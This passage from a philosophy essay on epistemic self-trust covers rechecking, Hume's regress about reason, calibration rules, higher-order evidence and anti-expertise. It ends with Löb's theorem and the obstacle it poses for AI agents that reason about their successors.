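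Suppose her employer calls halfway through and asks what the column comes to. She will probably say something like "I think it's 4,182, but let me finish checking." Friedman admits that sentences like this sound better than the one about Morse, and suggests that "I think" is a hedge. If so, the woman has already suspended her belief in the total. Woodard could say that she still believes it and is being careful. They agree that she should finish the addition, and disagree mainly about how much doubt "belief" allows.

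### Opinions held on the way

Julia Staffel offers another way to describe the woman's state of mind. She calls the provisional opinions people hold partway through reasoning transitional attitudes. By the twenty-fifth figure, for example, the woman may think the total will be a little over four thousand, and she can add the last five without being inconsistent. If her attitude to 4,182 during the second addition is also transitional, it needn't conflict with continuing to add.

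This works well for someone who hasn't finished. It is less clear that it helps with double-checking, because the woman had finished and may already have paid a bill based on her answer. Perhaps 4,182 became provisional again when she picked up her pencil to check it. That is close to Friedman's view, except that the woman keeps a working answer, whereas Friedman would have her suspend judgement. If it didn't, she still has a settled belief in the answer to an open question.

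Woodard points out that her opponents' argument would still work if they replaced suspended judgement with an in-between attitude, as long as that attitude is the right one for an inquirer and is incompatible with belief. So transitional attitudes explain how the woman can have an opinion during the check, but they don't settle whether that opinion can be a belief.

### Going back to the stove

One check may be harmless, but people can check too much. *Checking Again* (Friedman 2019) describes a man who turns off the stove after breakfast, looks at the dial before he leaves, and then wonders whether he saw it properly. He looks again, then goes back and feels the burner. He gets a neighbour to look, starts to doubt the neighbour, and calls a friend. He is obviously wasting his morning, but his evidence gets better each time, so it is hard to say what else could be wrong with what he does.

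Friedman thinks there is something epistemically wrong with the man's repeated checking of the stove. He alternates between believing that it is off and suspending judgement. She allows that the same evidence can sometimes justify either attitude, so double-checking can be sensible. A patient hopes the doctors will look at the chart even if they already know which arm to amputate. But evidence can become too strong to justify suspending judgement. Someone who has just been chatting to Joe on the sofa at a party can't step out of the room and reasonably say that she has no view on whether he is there. As the man keeps checking, his evidence about the stove will eventually become that strong. After that, he can reopen the question only by suspending judgement without justification, even if he knows that another check would give him still more evidence.

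She tentatively suggests that this point comes when he knows that the stove is off and it is also clear to him that he knows, though she doesn't claim to know exactly where it lies. Knowing alone can't be enough, because she has allowed people to double-check what they know.

The argument depends on the premise that anyone who inquires suspends judgement. If Woodard is right to reject it, the man could keep checking without ever having an unjustified attitude, and Friedman would need another explanation of what the man does wrong. Falbo's rule doesn't provide one as long as each check might improve his position a little.

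The improvements do become very small. Suppose each of the woman's additions is right 80 percent of the time, her errors are independent, and a second wrong addition has a one-in-ten chance of giving the same wrong total as the first. If the second addition also comes to 4,182, her credence in that total should rise from 0.8 to about 0.994. If a third agrees, it should rise to about 0.9998. The third addition takes another ten minutes and raises her credence by less than 0.01. Ordinary impatience seems enough to explain why she should stop, although we also need a separate account of what a thinker can expect to gain from more thinking. If she repeats the same misreading each time, the third addition may be worth even less. Friedman similarly notes that repeating the same test soon becomes pointless.

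### A feeling instead of a verdict

Tanesini thinks that feelings sometimes have to end an inquiry. In *Metacognition of Inferential Transitions*, Shea explains how a feeling could do this without the thinker making a judgement about themselves. Metacognition is the monitoring and control of one's own thinking.

He starts from an example of Paul Boghossian's. Whenever a highly strung man thinks "I'm having so much fun", he then thinks that there is so much suffering in the world. The first thought causes the second, but the second doesn't seem to him to follow from it. In ordinary reasoning the conclusion does seem to follow, and philosophers disagree about what makes the difference. One suggestion is that the thinker also believes that the premises support the conclusion. But this belief looks like one more premise. The thinker would then have to see that the conclusion follows from the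 longer list of premises, and would need yet another belief for that.

Shea suggests that what is missing is a feeling of reliability that comes with the step. Psychologists have found signals of this general kind in perception, memory and action. They vary with features of a mental process, such as how smoothly it runs or how reliable it is, and they affect what happens next. When a signal indicates uncertainty, people are more likely to stop and reflect or to look for more information. Some animals show such signals, and so do infants who have no concept of belief. So a feeling can lead the woman to recheck her column without her first judging that she is bad at adding today.

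Psychologists have found this elsewhere, and Shea thinks it plausible that it extends to inference. An experiment by Thompson and colleagues (2011) comes closer to testing inference. People gave a first answer to a reasoning problem, rated how right it felt, and could then rethink it. A weaker "feeling of rightness" went with longer rethinking and more changed answers, as one would expect if the feeling helps determine whether people go on thinking. This alone doesn't prove that the feeling has this effect, since a confusing problem might both feel less right and take longer. It also doesn't show that people were rational to be guided by the feeling, because a changed answer needn't be a better one. Shea points out that an invalid step can feel right, and that someone can fail to see why a valid step in a proof follows.

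These feelings can also go wrong for reasons that have little to do with the problem at hand. In *Epistemic emotions and self-trust*, Bortolan (2024) argues that how much people trust themselves affects which feelings they have when they think. She draws on Jones's work on how prejudice can weaken people's trust in their own intellect. If colleagues never take the woman's figures seriously, she may start to feel doubt about correct totals. She would then check more than a man who adds no better but whom everyone believes.

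Checking can weaken confidence. Van den Hout and Kindt (2003) had people repeatedly check a virtual gas stove, which made them less confident in their memory of it, though no less accurate. Later experiments have replicated the result. Friedman mentions explanations of compulsive checking in which the checker sees that a switch is off but soon can't properly recall it. In the stove experiment, people could still recall the answer but trusted it less. If someone checks because she is unsure, and each check leaves her less sure, she could easily keep going back.

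Repetition alone can't explain why repeated checking can weaken trust, since climbers who fall on a rope again and again come to trust it. One difference may be that a climber practising falls is learning to stop asking whether the rope will hold, while a person checking a stove keeps asking whether it is off.

The people at the virtual stove may have started with too much confidence, so the fall in their confidence doesn't show that they ended up with too little. If someone is 95 percent confident of memories that are right 80 percent of the time, a fall to 80 percent makes her better calibrated. To tell whether confidence has fallen too far, one has to compare it with how often the memories are right. Knowing that they are right as often as before isn't enough. Whether to check again also depends on how bad a mistake would be. Someone may have good reason to check the gas even when she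 is 99 percent sure it is off, and no good reason to check an empty shed that she is only 60 percent sure she locked.

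## Does doubting one's own reasoning wear confidence away?

The people who kept checking a virtual stove lost some confidence in their memories. Hume argued that someone who strictly followed the rules of logic would lose all confidence in her conclusions just by reflecting on how often she makes mistakes.

Suppose the woman has worked out from her books that the shop made a profit in March, and her credence in this is 0.9. Hume would have her lower it to allow for her mistakes, then lower it again because she may have misjudged how often she makes them, and so on without end. He thought each step weakens the original belief, even when it supports her earlier judgment, and that nothing finite can survive endless reductions.

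Hume thought a sceptic could use reason to discredit reason without needing any of it to survive. He rejected the quick reply that if sceptics' reasoning is good, then reasoning is worth something, and if it is bad, nobody needs to worry about it. He pictured Reason as a ruler and the sceptic as her enemy, carrying a licence that she has signed and sealed. The licence gets its authority from her, so it weakens as she does, until neither has any authority left.

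Hume gives a psychological explanation for why nobody actually loses all their beliefs this way. After a step or two, the mind strains, the ideas become faint, and the reflections lose their influence on belief. He compares this to a tragic hero who is so witty about his misfortunes that he fails to move the audience. But if people keep their beliefs only because they can't follow the argument far enough, the argument might still be sound. Many philosophers have thought it plainly isn't. *Scepticism with regard to Reason* reports David Stove's opinion that Hume's *Of scepticism with regard to reason* contains "one of the worst arguments ever to impose itself on a man of genius".

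### What multiplying leaves out

Hume gives no figures. If each judgement in the series has a 0.9 chance of being right, and the woman sets her credence by multiplying these chances together, it falls from 0.9 to 0.81, then to 0.73, and is below 0.1 by the 22nd judgement.

Multiplying is right for a column of figures, where a single slip spoils the total. It is wrong here because the shop may have made a profit even if she reasoned badly about it. Say she is 90 percent sure that her reasoning was sound, and thinks that if it wasn't, the chance of a profit is one half. Then her credence should be

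0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86.

The 0.81 she gets by multiplying leaves out the cases in which she went wrong and the claim is true anyway. The mistake is easier to see with the opposite claim, that the shop made no profit. Multiplying lowers her credence in that too, from 0.1 to 0.09, so her two credences add up to 0.9 instead of 1. If she keeps multiplying, both approach 0, and she ends up practically certain that the shop neither made a profit nor failed to make one. Hume expected the argument to end in suspended judgement, but a credence of 0 in a claim is certainty that it is false.

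Endless reductions also needn't add up to much, as Roush, Allen and Herbert point out in *Skepticism about Reasoning* (2012). If the woman's credence drops by 0.1, then by 0.05, then by 0.025, and so on, it never falls below 0.7. Mathematicians already knew about such series in Hume's time. Hume may have assumed that all the reductions were the same size, but he gives no reason to think so.

He also doesn't explain why every doubt should lower confidence in the original belief. When the woman doubts her low opinion of her own bookkeeping, she may have been too hard on herself, in which case her confidence in the profit should go back up. Roush and colleagues reconstruct the argument in three ways, and the belief doesn't automatically disappear in any of them. Depending on the facts, it could vanish, settle at a lower level, go up and down forever, or even end up stronger than it began. They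 also show that supposing one's reason is weak can't make every claim less credible, because it makes the claim that one's reason is weak certain.

Millican (2018), in *Hume's Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason*, raises a more basic objection, that reason doesn't oblige anyone to keep repeating the correction. He thinks philosophers missed this because they didn't look at specific examples.

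### A record of being too sure

Suppose the woman has kept a record of several hundred yes-or-no judgements about her accounts, and has since learnt the right answers. Seventy percent of the claims she gave a credence of 0.9 were true, as were 60 percent of those she gave 0.7 and half of those she gave 0.5. The record fits the rule that a claim she gives credence x deserves credence 0.25 + 0.5x. She would have a record like this if half of her judgements were sound and the other half were no better than coin tosses.

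The formula gives 0.7 for the profit in March. It also raises her credence in the opposite claim from 0.1 to 0.3, so the two still add up to 1.

If she treats 0.7 as one more fallible judgement and keeps applying the formula, she gets 0.6, then 0.55, then 0.525. Each step halves the distance to 0.5, so her credence approaches 0.5 without ever reaching it. This version of Hume's argument is better than the one that multiplies probabilities, because a credence of 0.5 on a yes-or-no question is something like suspended judgement.

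Her mistake is to apply the formula more than once. The record describes her opinions before she corrected them. If she lowers 100 claims from 0.9 to 0.7, about 70 of them will be true, so she is already calibrated. Only 60 percent of the claims she originally put at 0.7 were right, but she felt less sure of those from the start, and the claim about the March profit was not among them.

Repeating the correction makes her less accurate, as measured by the Brier score. With 70 of the 100 claims true, her average penalty is 0.25 if she leaves them all at 0.9, and 0.21 if she corrects them once. A second correction raises it to 0.22 and a third to about 0.23. With further corrections, her confidence approaches 0.5 and the penalty climbs back towards 0.25, where it was before she corrected anything.

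If she doubts the record and thinks the true figure for her 0.9s is equally likely to be 60 or 80 percent, the average is 70 percent, so her credence should stay at 70 percent. If she remembers leaving out some embarrassing mistakes, she should lower it by an amount that depends on how many she left out. She can't work out whether to raise or lower her credence merely from knowing that she could be wrong about her record.

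### Matching confidence to reliability

Roush, in *Second Guessing*, turns this kind of correction into a general rule. In her example, a witness sees a murder at first hand and has credence 0.95 that John did it. She then learns that psychologists have found confident eyewitnesses to be overconfident. She has no new evidence about John himself, but it seems that she should become less sure. Roush's rule for such cases is

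P(q | P(q) = n and PR(q | P(q) = n) = z) = z.

Here q is the claim that John did it, P stands for the witness's credences, PR stands for objective probabilities, and the vertical bar means "given that". If the witness's credence in q is n, and the objective probability of q when she is that confident is z, then her credence should become z. For example, if witnesses as confident as she is are right 70 percent of the time, and she has no reason to think she differs from them, she should lower her credence from 0.95 to 0.7.

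Roush derives this from the Principal Principle, the principle that one's credence in a claim should match what one takes its objective probability to be. For example, someone who knows that a bent coin has a 60 percent chance of landing heads should have credence 0.6 in heads. If the witness has credence 0.95 in q, and the objective probability of q when she has that credence is 0.7, then the objective probability of q seems to be 0.7, so her credence should also be 0.7.

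This conflicts with a principle that several philosophers have found almost impossible to deny. The principle is that one's credence in q, given that one's credence in q is n, should be n. Roush accepts it for someone who knows nothing else relevant, since merely noticing that one is 95 percent sure is no reason to be more or less sure. But the witness has also learnt how often people like her are wrong.

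The rule can lower a person's confidence, but it can also raise it if she finds out that she has been too timid. The size of the correction depends on how unreliable she turns out to be. A small chance of error justifies only a small loss of confidence and doesn't make every view equally likely. Roush mentions creationists who overlook this when they argue that, since science is fallible, their view deserves an equal place in science lessons.

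The rule also doesn't restart Hume's regress. Roush intends z to be the person's estimate of her reliability given everything relevant she knows about how she reached her opinion. When the woman asks how reliable her corrected credence of 0.7 is, she knows she has already corrected it, and her record shows that such claims are true 70 percent of the time. So the rule leaves her credence at 0.7.

Roush admits that the rule appears to be coherent only for people who are less than certain, or less than fully accurate, about their own credences. If a coherent witness were rightly certain that her credence was 0.95, supposing that it was 0.95 would add nothing new, so on that supposition her credence would have to stay at 0.95. Roush replies that a person's level of confidence is an empirical matter, even for that person, so rationality doesn't require her to know it perfectly. It is still odd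 that better self-knowledge should hinder self-correction. Roush attributes this to the way probability theory treats certainties, but not everyone accepts her position. Her acknowledgements mention that two colleagues, Brian Skyrms and Teddy Seidenfeld, think she is incoherent.

Another objection is that the rule gives no credit for reasoning well. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt*, Anton and Ana have the same evidence. Anton correctly concludes that it supports q, and Ana wrongly concludes that it supports the opposite. Both then learn that people in their condition are right only 60 percent of the time. If each adopts a credence of 0.6 in their own conclusion, Anton seems no more rational than Ana, although only he understood the evidence. Paulina Sliwa and Sophie Horowitz raised this objection to a simpler rule, but it seems to apply to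 Roush's too.

They suggest that both people should give credence 0.6 to whatever the evidence *really* supports. Ana can't follow this advice, because she has misread the evidence and doesn't know it, but she could follow Roush's rule. Anton did do better than Ana, but that was before either of them heard the news about their reliability, and the rule only covers how to respond to that news.

A practical difficulty is that nobody lives long enough to learn exactly how reliable they are on a given question in given circumstances, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. People have to estimate it from studies of others and from their own patchy records. *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* raises a theoretical difficulty. It considers treating one's own reasoning like any other instrument, and argues that this can't coherently accommodate doubts that make a person unsure what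 rationality requires. (Whether an agent in that position can still be guided by its own opinions is a further question.)

### A proof at 11,000 feet

The conflict is sharper when the reasoning in doubt was correct. Christensen's *Rationality for the Self-Aware* describes a pilot, Amelia, who is flying an unpressurised plane and wonders whether she has enough fuel to reach Sitka. She reads her instruments, does some mental arithmetic with a formula she knows, and becomes confident that she does. Then she notices that she is at 11,000 feet, where the risk of hypoxia is high. Hypoxia is a shortage of oxygen that impairs judgement, often while making people feel particularly good. In fact Amelia isn't affected, and her arithmetic is perfect.

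Philosophers call what she learns from the altimeter higher-order evidence because it bears on how reliable her thinking is, while the instrument readings about her fuel are first-order evidence. Christensen thinks she should become less confident that she can reach Sitka, by an amount that depends on the risk that her thinking is impaired. For example, suppose there is an even chance that she is hypoxic, and that pilots answer such yes-or-no questions correctly 99 percent of the time with enough oxygen and 60 percent of the time without it. Her confidence should then be about 80 percent, which is too low for flying on to Sitka but well above the 50 percent that would mean she had no opinion.

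Christensen thinks a person should judge the reliability of a piece of reasoning without relying on that reasoning. Amelia would break this rule if she argued that the formula shows she has enough fuel, and that is the answer she got, so the altitude evidently hasn't affected her arithmetic. Christensen calls this argument blatantly irrational because it relies on the arithmetic that is in doubt. Roxanne made a similar mistake when she tested her petrol gauge against its own readings.

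Surprisingly, this means that someone on the ground with the same readings, formula and news about the altitude could reasonably be sure that the plane has enough fuel, while Amelia, who did the sum just as well, could not. If she has a radio, she should read out her figures and ask someone else to do the calculation. Doing it again herself would help less, since hypoxia could spoil the second calculation as easily as the first.

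Hypoxia could also impair her thinking about hypoxia, which looks like Hume's regress again. But reading an altimeter and remembering one fact about altitude presumably require less mental clarity than the arithmetic does, so she can trust her doubt about her answer more than the answer itself.

In another version of the story, Amelia passes the time with a logic puzzle. Before take-off, a reliable friend wrote down two things for her about other people's birthdays:

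- A: Exactly one of Karla and Kayla has a birthday in May.
- B: If Kayla's birthday isn't in May, then Layla's and Lola's both are.

Before she sees the altimeter, she works out a further claim, C, that if Karla's birthday is in May, so is Layla's. This is correct, because if Karla's birthday is in May, Kayla's isn't, and so Layla's and Lola's both are.

Christensen thinks she should lose considerable confidence in C. But she has no reason to doubt A or B, since her friend is still reliable and the altitude has no bearing on birthdays. If her credence that A and B are both true is 0.95 and her credence in C drops to 0.7, she is incoherent, because A and B together entail C. If she stays at 0.95 in C, she ignores evidence that she can't do logic reliably. Christensen concludes that ideals of rationality can conflict. He thinks losing confidence in C is clearly the better choice, but that even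 then she falls short of an ideal.

He regards this as an interesting discovery. It doesn't mean that Amelia is to blame for anything. Once people can get evidence about their own thinking, some of it is bound to mislead them. The same conflict also arises in more ordinary cases. The woman who is 80 percent confident of a total that her figures entail is incoherent in the same way, and she has good reason to be. But she hasn't yet established the total beyond doubt, whereas Amelia has found a valid proof and is still supposed to doubt its conclusion.

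Some philosophers try to avoid the conflict by distinguishing two senses of "rational", one that requires coherence and another that requires respect for higher-order evidence. Others say it is indeterminate what rationality requires of Amelia. A more direct response is to deny that she should lose confidence at all.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several versions of this last view. Brian Weatherson and Allen Coates argue that a rule still applies to someone who has evidence that she has broken it. Amelia's instruments support the conclusion that she has enough fuel, so on their view she ought to believe it. Ralph Wedgwood holds that real support is enough to justify a belief, whether or not the believer has correct views about that support. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio argues that any fully general rule for weighing such doubts against the original reasoning runs into paradoxes.

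On this view, Amelia could rationally believe that she has enough fuel while also believing that her evidence probably doesn't show it. Horowitz objects that Amelia would then have to attribute her true belief to luck. If hypoxia made her ignore the altimeter, she would even have to think she was lucky to have hypoxia, since without it she would have weighed her evidence properly and reached a false conclusion. If she reasoned like this often enough, she could build up a record of successes as worthless as Roxanne's.

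The first-order view does better with the birthdays, because it lets Amelia keep her confidence in C and stay coherent. But it gives a pilot no help. A hundred pilots at 11,000 feet could all feel sure that their figures supported their conclusions. If they all tried to follow their first-order evidence, they would all stay confident, including those who had made mistakes and couldn't tell. Defenders can answer that a standard for good reasoning doesn't have to be useful as advice. "Add correctly" is a good standard, even though people who make mistakes usually don't know it. That seems fair, but Amelia already tried to add correctly, and she still has to decide how much to rely on the answer.

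### How little can one trust one's own opinions?

Amelia thinks only that her arithmetic may be unreliable. It would be stranger to think that most of her present opinions are wrong. Egan and Elga (2005), in *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid*, distinguish an unreliable faculty, which doesn't track the truth well, from an anti-reliable one, which tends to get things wrong. They think the two call for very different responses. An anti-reliable source can be very informative. If a petrol gauge shows "full" whenever the tank is empty and "empty" whenever it is full, the driver can read it backwards.

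In *Epistemic Self-Respect*, Christensen (2007) recounts Egan and Elga's example of a geologist, Professor X, who looks up Professor Z's record and concludes that Z is an anti-expert, someone whose opinions about geology are highly inaccurate. She then discovers that she is Z. Egan and Elga think she should now change her opinions about geology so that she is no longer an anti-expert. She can still think her old opinions were terrible, but she can't reasonably think this of the opinions she now holds.

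The argument is simplest for outright belief. Someone is an anti-expert about rain if she believes it is raining when it isn't, or doesn't believe it is raining when it is. Roy Sorensen pointed out that nobody who is consistent and knows her own beliefs can believe this about herself. If she believes it is raining, she knows she does, so being an anti-expert would mean that it isn't raining, which contradicts her belief. If she doesn't believe it is raining, she knows that too, so being an anti-expert would mean that it is raining, and she would have to believe it after all.

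Egan and Elga extend the result to credences, using the Brier score. A single claim is enough to see why it holds. If a coherent agent knows that her credence in the claim is c, she expects a penalty of

c × (1 − c)² + (1 − c) × c² = c(1 − c).

The penalty she expects is never more than 0.25, which is the penalty for a credence of 0.5. The same limit applies to the average penalty she expects over any number of claims. So whatever she has learnt about her past mistakes, she can't expect her present credences to do worse than answering 0.5 to every question. Other people can expect her penalty to be much higher. If they know she is 90 percent confident of something false, they know her penalty is 0.81.

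Christensen objects that Egan and Elga assume an agent who is certain what her own credences are, and he doubts that even an ideally rational agent would be. To show why this matters, he imagines psychologists telling him that he probably has a credence of about 0.0001 that he is the Messiah. He can reasonably think that if he does have this credence, it is far too high, because even then the chance that he is the Messiah must be less than one in a million. This is coherent as long as he thinks he is unlikely to have that credence.

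He can't take the same attitude to a credence he is fairly sure he has. Suppose he is planning a walk around London and has credence 0.8 that it will be sunny. He is 90 percent sure that his credence is 0.8, but he suspects he is too optimistic, so he thinks that if his credence is 0.8, the chance of sun is only 0.6. Coherence then requires his credence in sun to be between 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 and 0.54 + 0.1 = 0.64, so his credence of 0.8 is incoherent. He can fix this by lowering it, much as Roush's rule would have him do.

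Christensen concludes that this sort of self-respect is just respect for evidence. The same arithmetic would apply to his wife's forecast if he were fairly sure what it was and her credence were close to his own.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a puzzle about how self-doubt can lead anyone to change their mind. If Professor X thinks only her past self was an anti-expert, she seems to have no reason to revise her present opinions, and if she thinks her present self is one, she is incoherent. But she inherited her present opinions from her past self. Learning that they came from a bad source is a good reason to give them up, and she is incoherent only if she keeps them.

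Bommarito (2010), in *Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise*, argues that real people are sometimes more rational for believing that they are anti-experts. A man who always feels sure that his hotel is to the left, and is usually wrong, might do well to remind himself of this and turn right. By the time he turns, though, he presumably thinks that the hotel is on the right, so he distrusts his sense of direction but trusts his present conclusion.

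Egan and Elga's argument requires only a very low minimum of self-trust, and this too is trust in present conclusions. An agent could meet it without trusting its epistemic process at all. If the woman decided that her bookkeeping was worthless, she could give credence 0.5 to each of a hundred unrelated yes-or-no questions about her accounts and expect an average penalty of exactly 0.25. She would then have an excellent reason to hire an accountant and none to go over the books again herself.

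## Can a reasoner that works by proof trust its own proofs?

Unlike the woman who doubted her bookkeeping, some reasoners have no degrees of confidence. They accept a claim once they have proved it from their axioms, and otherwise have no opinion. The usual example in logic is a reasoner that uses Peano arithmetic, a short list of axioms about the whole numbers from which most familiar facts about them follow. Given the woman's thirty figures, it can prove that they add up to 4,182. It can recheck the proof line by line and has no difficulty accepting the result.

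So it can trust a present conclusion. To trust its process, it would have to accept something more general, "if I can prove P, then P", for every claim P. Logicians write □P for "P is provable", which turns this into

□P → P.

Logicians call the full list of statements of the form "if I can prove P, then P", one for each P, a soundness schema or reflection principle. (The Reflection principle for credences is different.) In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that the reasoner can prove one of these statements only when it can prove P itself. Yet the schema seems a modest requirement, since the reasoner behaves as if it were true every time it accepts a proof.

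### A sentence that says "if I am provable, then P"

Peano arithmetic is about numbers, and proofs are not numbers. Kurt Gödel got round this in 1931 by giving every formula and every proof a code number, so that "P is provable" becomes a claim that a number of a certain kind exists. His method also produces sentences that refer to themselves. For any P, there is a sentence L that amounts to "if I am provable, then P". More exactly, the reasoner can prove

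L ↔ (□L → P).

Löb's proof also uses three facts about the reasoner:

- if it can prove a claim, it can prove that the claim is provable;
- it can prove that if P and "if P, then Q" are both provable, so is Q;
- it can prove that if P is provable, then it is provable that P is provable.

Now suppose the reasoner has proved □P → P for some particular P. It can continue as follows.

1. L implies "if L is provable, then P", because that is how L was built.
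2. So if L is provable, "if L is provable, then P" is provable too.
3. If L is provable, it is also provable that L is provable.
4. From steps 2 and 3, if L is provable, then P is provable.
5. By assumption, if P is provable, then P. So if L is provable, then P.
6. Step 5 is exactly what L says, so the reasoner has now proved L.
7. Since it has proved L, it can prove that L is provable.
8. From steps 5 and 7, P.

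This argument works for any claim P. Let P be the false claim that the column comes to 4,192. If the reasoner could prove "if I can prove that the total is 4,192, then it is 4,192", it could also prove that the total is 4,192. Since it can already prove that the total is *not* 4,192, it would be inconsistent. So for a claim the reasoner can refute, trusting its proofs amounts to saying that it will never contradict itself. A consistent reasoner of this kind can't prove that. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a special case of Löb's.

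If P is the true statement that the total is 4,182, the reasoner can prove "if I prove P, then P is true", but only because it has already proved P, and P then follows from any assumption. Such a guarantee would be more useful for a statement the reasoner hasn't yet settled, such as Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The reasoner would then know in advance that any proof it found of the conjecture would be correct. By Löb's theorem, it can prove this guarantee only if it can prove the conjecture itself.

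If the reasoner's axioms are true, everything it proves is true as well, even though it can't prove that this is so. A comment under *[SEQ RERUN] You Provably Can’t Trust Yourself*, a page that revisits a 2008 post by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, rightly says that someone outside Peano arithmetic can take "Peano arithmetic proves only truths" as a premise. But it goes too far in saying that Löb's theorem falsifies the premise "I can prove only things which are true".

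Such a proof would have been poor evidence anyway. A contradiction implies every statement, so an inconsistent reasoner can also prove that all its proofs are sound. Lehrer's argument for self-trust had a similar weakness, because the crystal gazer could use it just as well.

### The patient who believes the doctor

The logician Raymond Smullyan put Löb's theorem in terms of belief in his puzzle book *Forever Undecided* (1987). Many of his puzzles take place on an island where every native is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. In a story adapted from one of his, a man with rheumatism goes to the island for a cure. His doctor, whom he trusts completely, has told him that the cure is largely psychological and will work if he believes it will. On the island he meets a native who says, "If you ever believe that I'm a knight, the cure will work."

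The patient reasons, "Suppose I come to believe that he's a knight. Then I'll believe what he said. I'll also know that I believe he's a knight, so I'll believe that the cure will work. And then, according to my doctor, it will. So if I ever believe he's a knight, the cure will work. That's what he said, so he is a knight." Now the patient believes that the native is a knight, and therefore that the cure will work.

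This is Löb's proof with belief in place of provability and the native's remark in place of L. The reasoning does no harm here because the doctor may well be right. But suppose the woman believed, for every claim, that if she believes it, it is true. A similar native could then convince her of 4,192, or of anything else. In arithmetic, no native is needed because Gödel's method always produces the required sentence.

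Real people can stop the argument by failing to draw an inference or by not noticing what they believe, but idealised believers usually can't. According to *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when self-referring sentences like L are added, and most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy use one of these logics. This happens because a logic of knowledge normally includes the rule that whatever an agent knows is true, which has the form □P → P. Many logics of belief include only the weaker rule that an agent never believes a contradiction, but that is still □P → P with a contradiction as P, so Löb's theorem yields the contradiction. The paper proposes two replacement logics that avoid this.

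### Trusting only a weaker reasoner

Löb's theorem limits what a reasoner can prove about its own proofs, but a stronger reasoner can vouch for a weaker one. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic, and let T₁ be T₀ with every statement of the form "if T₀ proves P, then P" added as an axiom. If T₀ proves only truths, so does T₁. A reasoner that uses T₁ can accept any result of T₀ without seeing the proof. But it can't vouch in the same way for proofs that use the new axioms. For that it would need a still stronger system, T₂, which would have the same limitation.

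So the reasoner can always trust the level below the one it is using, but never the one it is using. This resembles Alston's ropes, except that each new rope is stronger than the last.

In 1939, Alan Turing asked how much one could prove by repeatedly adding axioms to a theory, mostly axioms stating that the previous theory is consistent. He continued past the finite levels by combining T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on into one theory, the first infinite level, and then adding new axioms about that theory. He showed that if every number has some property that can be checked by calculation, then some theory just above the first infinite level proves that they all have it.

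The proof relies on a trick, so it shows less about the power of repeated self-trust than it seems to. Describing an infinite level requires a program that lists the levels below it, and many programs will do. Turing chose one that lists them correctly only if every number has the property, so anyone who trusts the program is already relying on the claim they wanted to prove. In 1962 Solomon Feferman used a stronger reflection principle to show that every true statement of arithmetic can be proved at some level of such a climb. His result has the same problem, because no mechanical method can pick out all and only the good descriptions of levels.

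Philosophers also dispute whether someone who accepts a theory has to take even the first step to a stronger theory. Feferman treated reflection principles as making explicit what a person already commits to by accepting the axioms. It would certainly be odd to accept all the axioms and rules of Peano arithmetic but have no view on whether its theorems are true.

Walter Dean objected in 2015 that this would make some reasonable positions impossible to hold. A finitist, for example, accepts reasoning about particular calculations but is wary of reasoning about all the numbers as a completed whole. Primitive recursive arithmetic, a weak theory, arguably captures everything she accepts. Adding a strong enough reflection principle to it gives all of Peano arithmetic, including much that she has reason to reject. If accepting the weak theory committed her to that principle, she couldn't remain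 a finitist.

The finitist can say that she accepts each theorem as she proves it but has no view about all of them at once. Defenders of the commitment will find this evasive. Martin Fischer, Leon Horsten and Carlo Nicolai have explored a possible middle way, which treats trust in a theory as one of Wright's unearned entitlements. Löb's theorem doesn't settle the dispute, but it does show that a reasoner can't move to the next level just by reasoning further from the axioms it has, and must accept something new.

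### An agent that must approve its successor

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, a draft from 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff turned Löb's theorem into a problem about action. Suppose agent A has some goal and acts only when it has proved that the action will achieve the goal. It wants to build B, which has the same axioms, the same goal and the same rule about acting, but more time to think. A can't predict which action B will choose, or it could take that action itself. So before it builds B, it has to prove, for every action that B might choose,

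□(the action achieves the goal) → the action achieves the goal.

This is the reflection principle again, limited to claims about what actions achieve, and A can't prove it in general if B reasons with the same axioms. A can approve B only if B's axioms are weaker. An agent that starts with T₅ could approve a successor with T₄, which could approve one with T₃, and after five generations the line would reach plain Peano arithmetic. An agent that wants to make itself more intelligent would have to weaken its logic each time. The same problem arises if B is A itself at a later time, which is why Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call it an obstacle for agents that modify themselves.

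A could trust a proof that B had already written down, because A could check it. A could also trust B if it could simulate everything B was going to do. But A can't trust conclusions that B will reach later by steps A hasn't foreseen, and getting such conclusions is the main reason to build B, or to return to a problem later.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found some ways to avoid the loss of strength. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes two of their constructions. In each, every agent in an infinite series can justify switching on the next, and none falls below some fixed level of logical strength. The paper calls these constructions clever but says they have "a nonstandard flavor". It also suggests letting B think but not act, so that A only ever has to approve B's judgement that a particular action is justified. For a program that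 rewrites itself, this could mean that some parts of the code are off limits. This arrangement may be sensible, but A keeps the final decision instead of handing over to a successor.

An agent could instead trust its later self without having any reason to. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that such agents tend to be consistent but untrustworthy. For example, suppose an agent has to press a button someday. Each morning it assumes that a later self will press the button, so it doesn't. Every later self assumes the same, so none of them ever presses it. *Embedded Agency* calls this the procrastination paradox. It is a practical version of idle thinking, since an agent that is sure its later selves will settle a question has no reason to settle it now.

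*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) still lists this obstacle among the difficulties for agents that reason about their successors, and describes the aim as reasoning about them without becoming inconsistent or too conservative. It also discusses Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine of 2003, a design for a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that it should. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) says that the obstacle rules out full certification of a successor, and settles for approximate trust over a limited period. This is correct if "full certification" means a proof that everything an equally strong successor concludes will be true, but someone building a successor may be satisfied with less.

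### Trust as leaving the later agent alone

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) drop the requirement for a proof of soundness. On their definition, an earlier agent trusts a later one if, given the chance, the earlier agent would not prefer to modify the later one. Trust in this sense always depends on which modifications are available. If an agent with certain properties is never motivated to change them, the properties "tile", like a pattern repeated across a floor.

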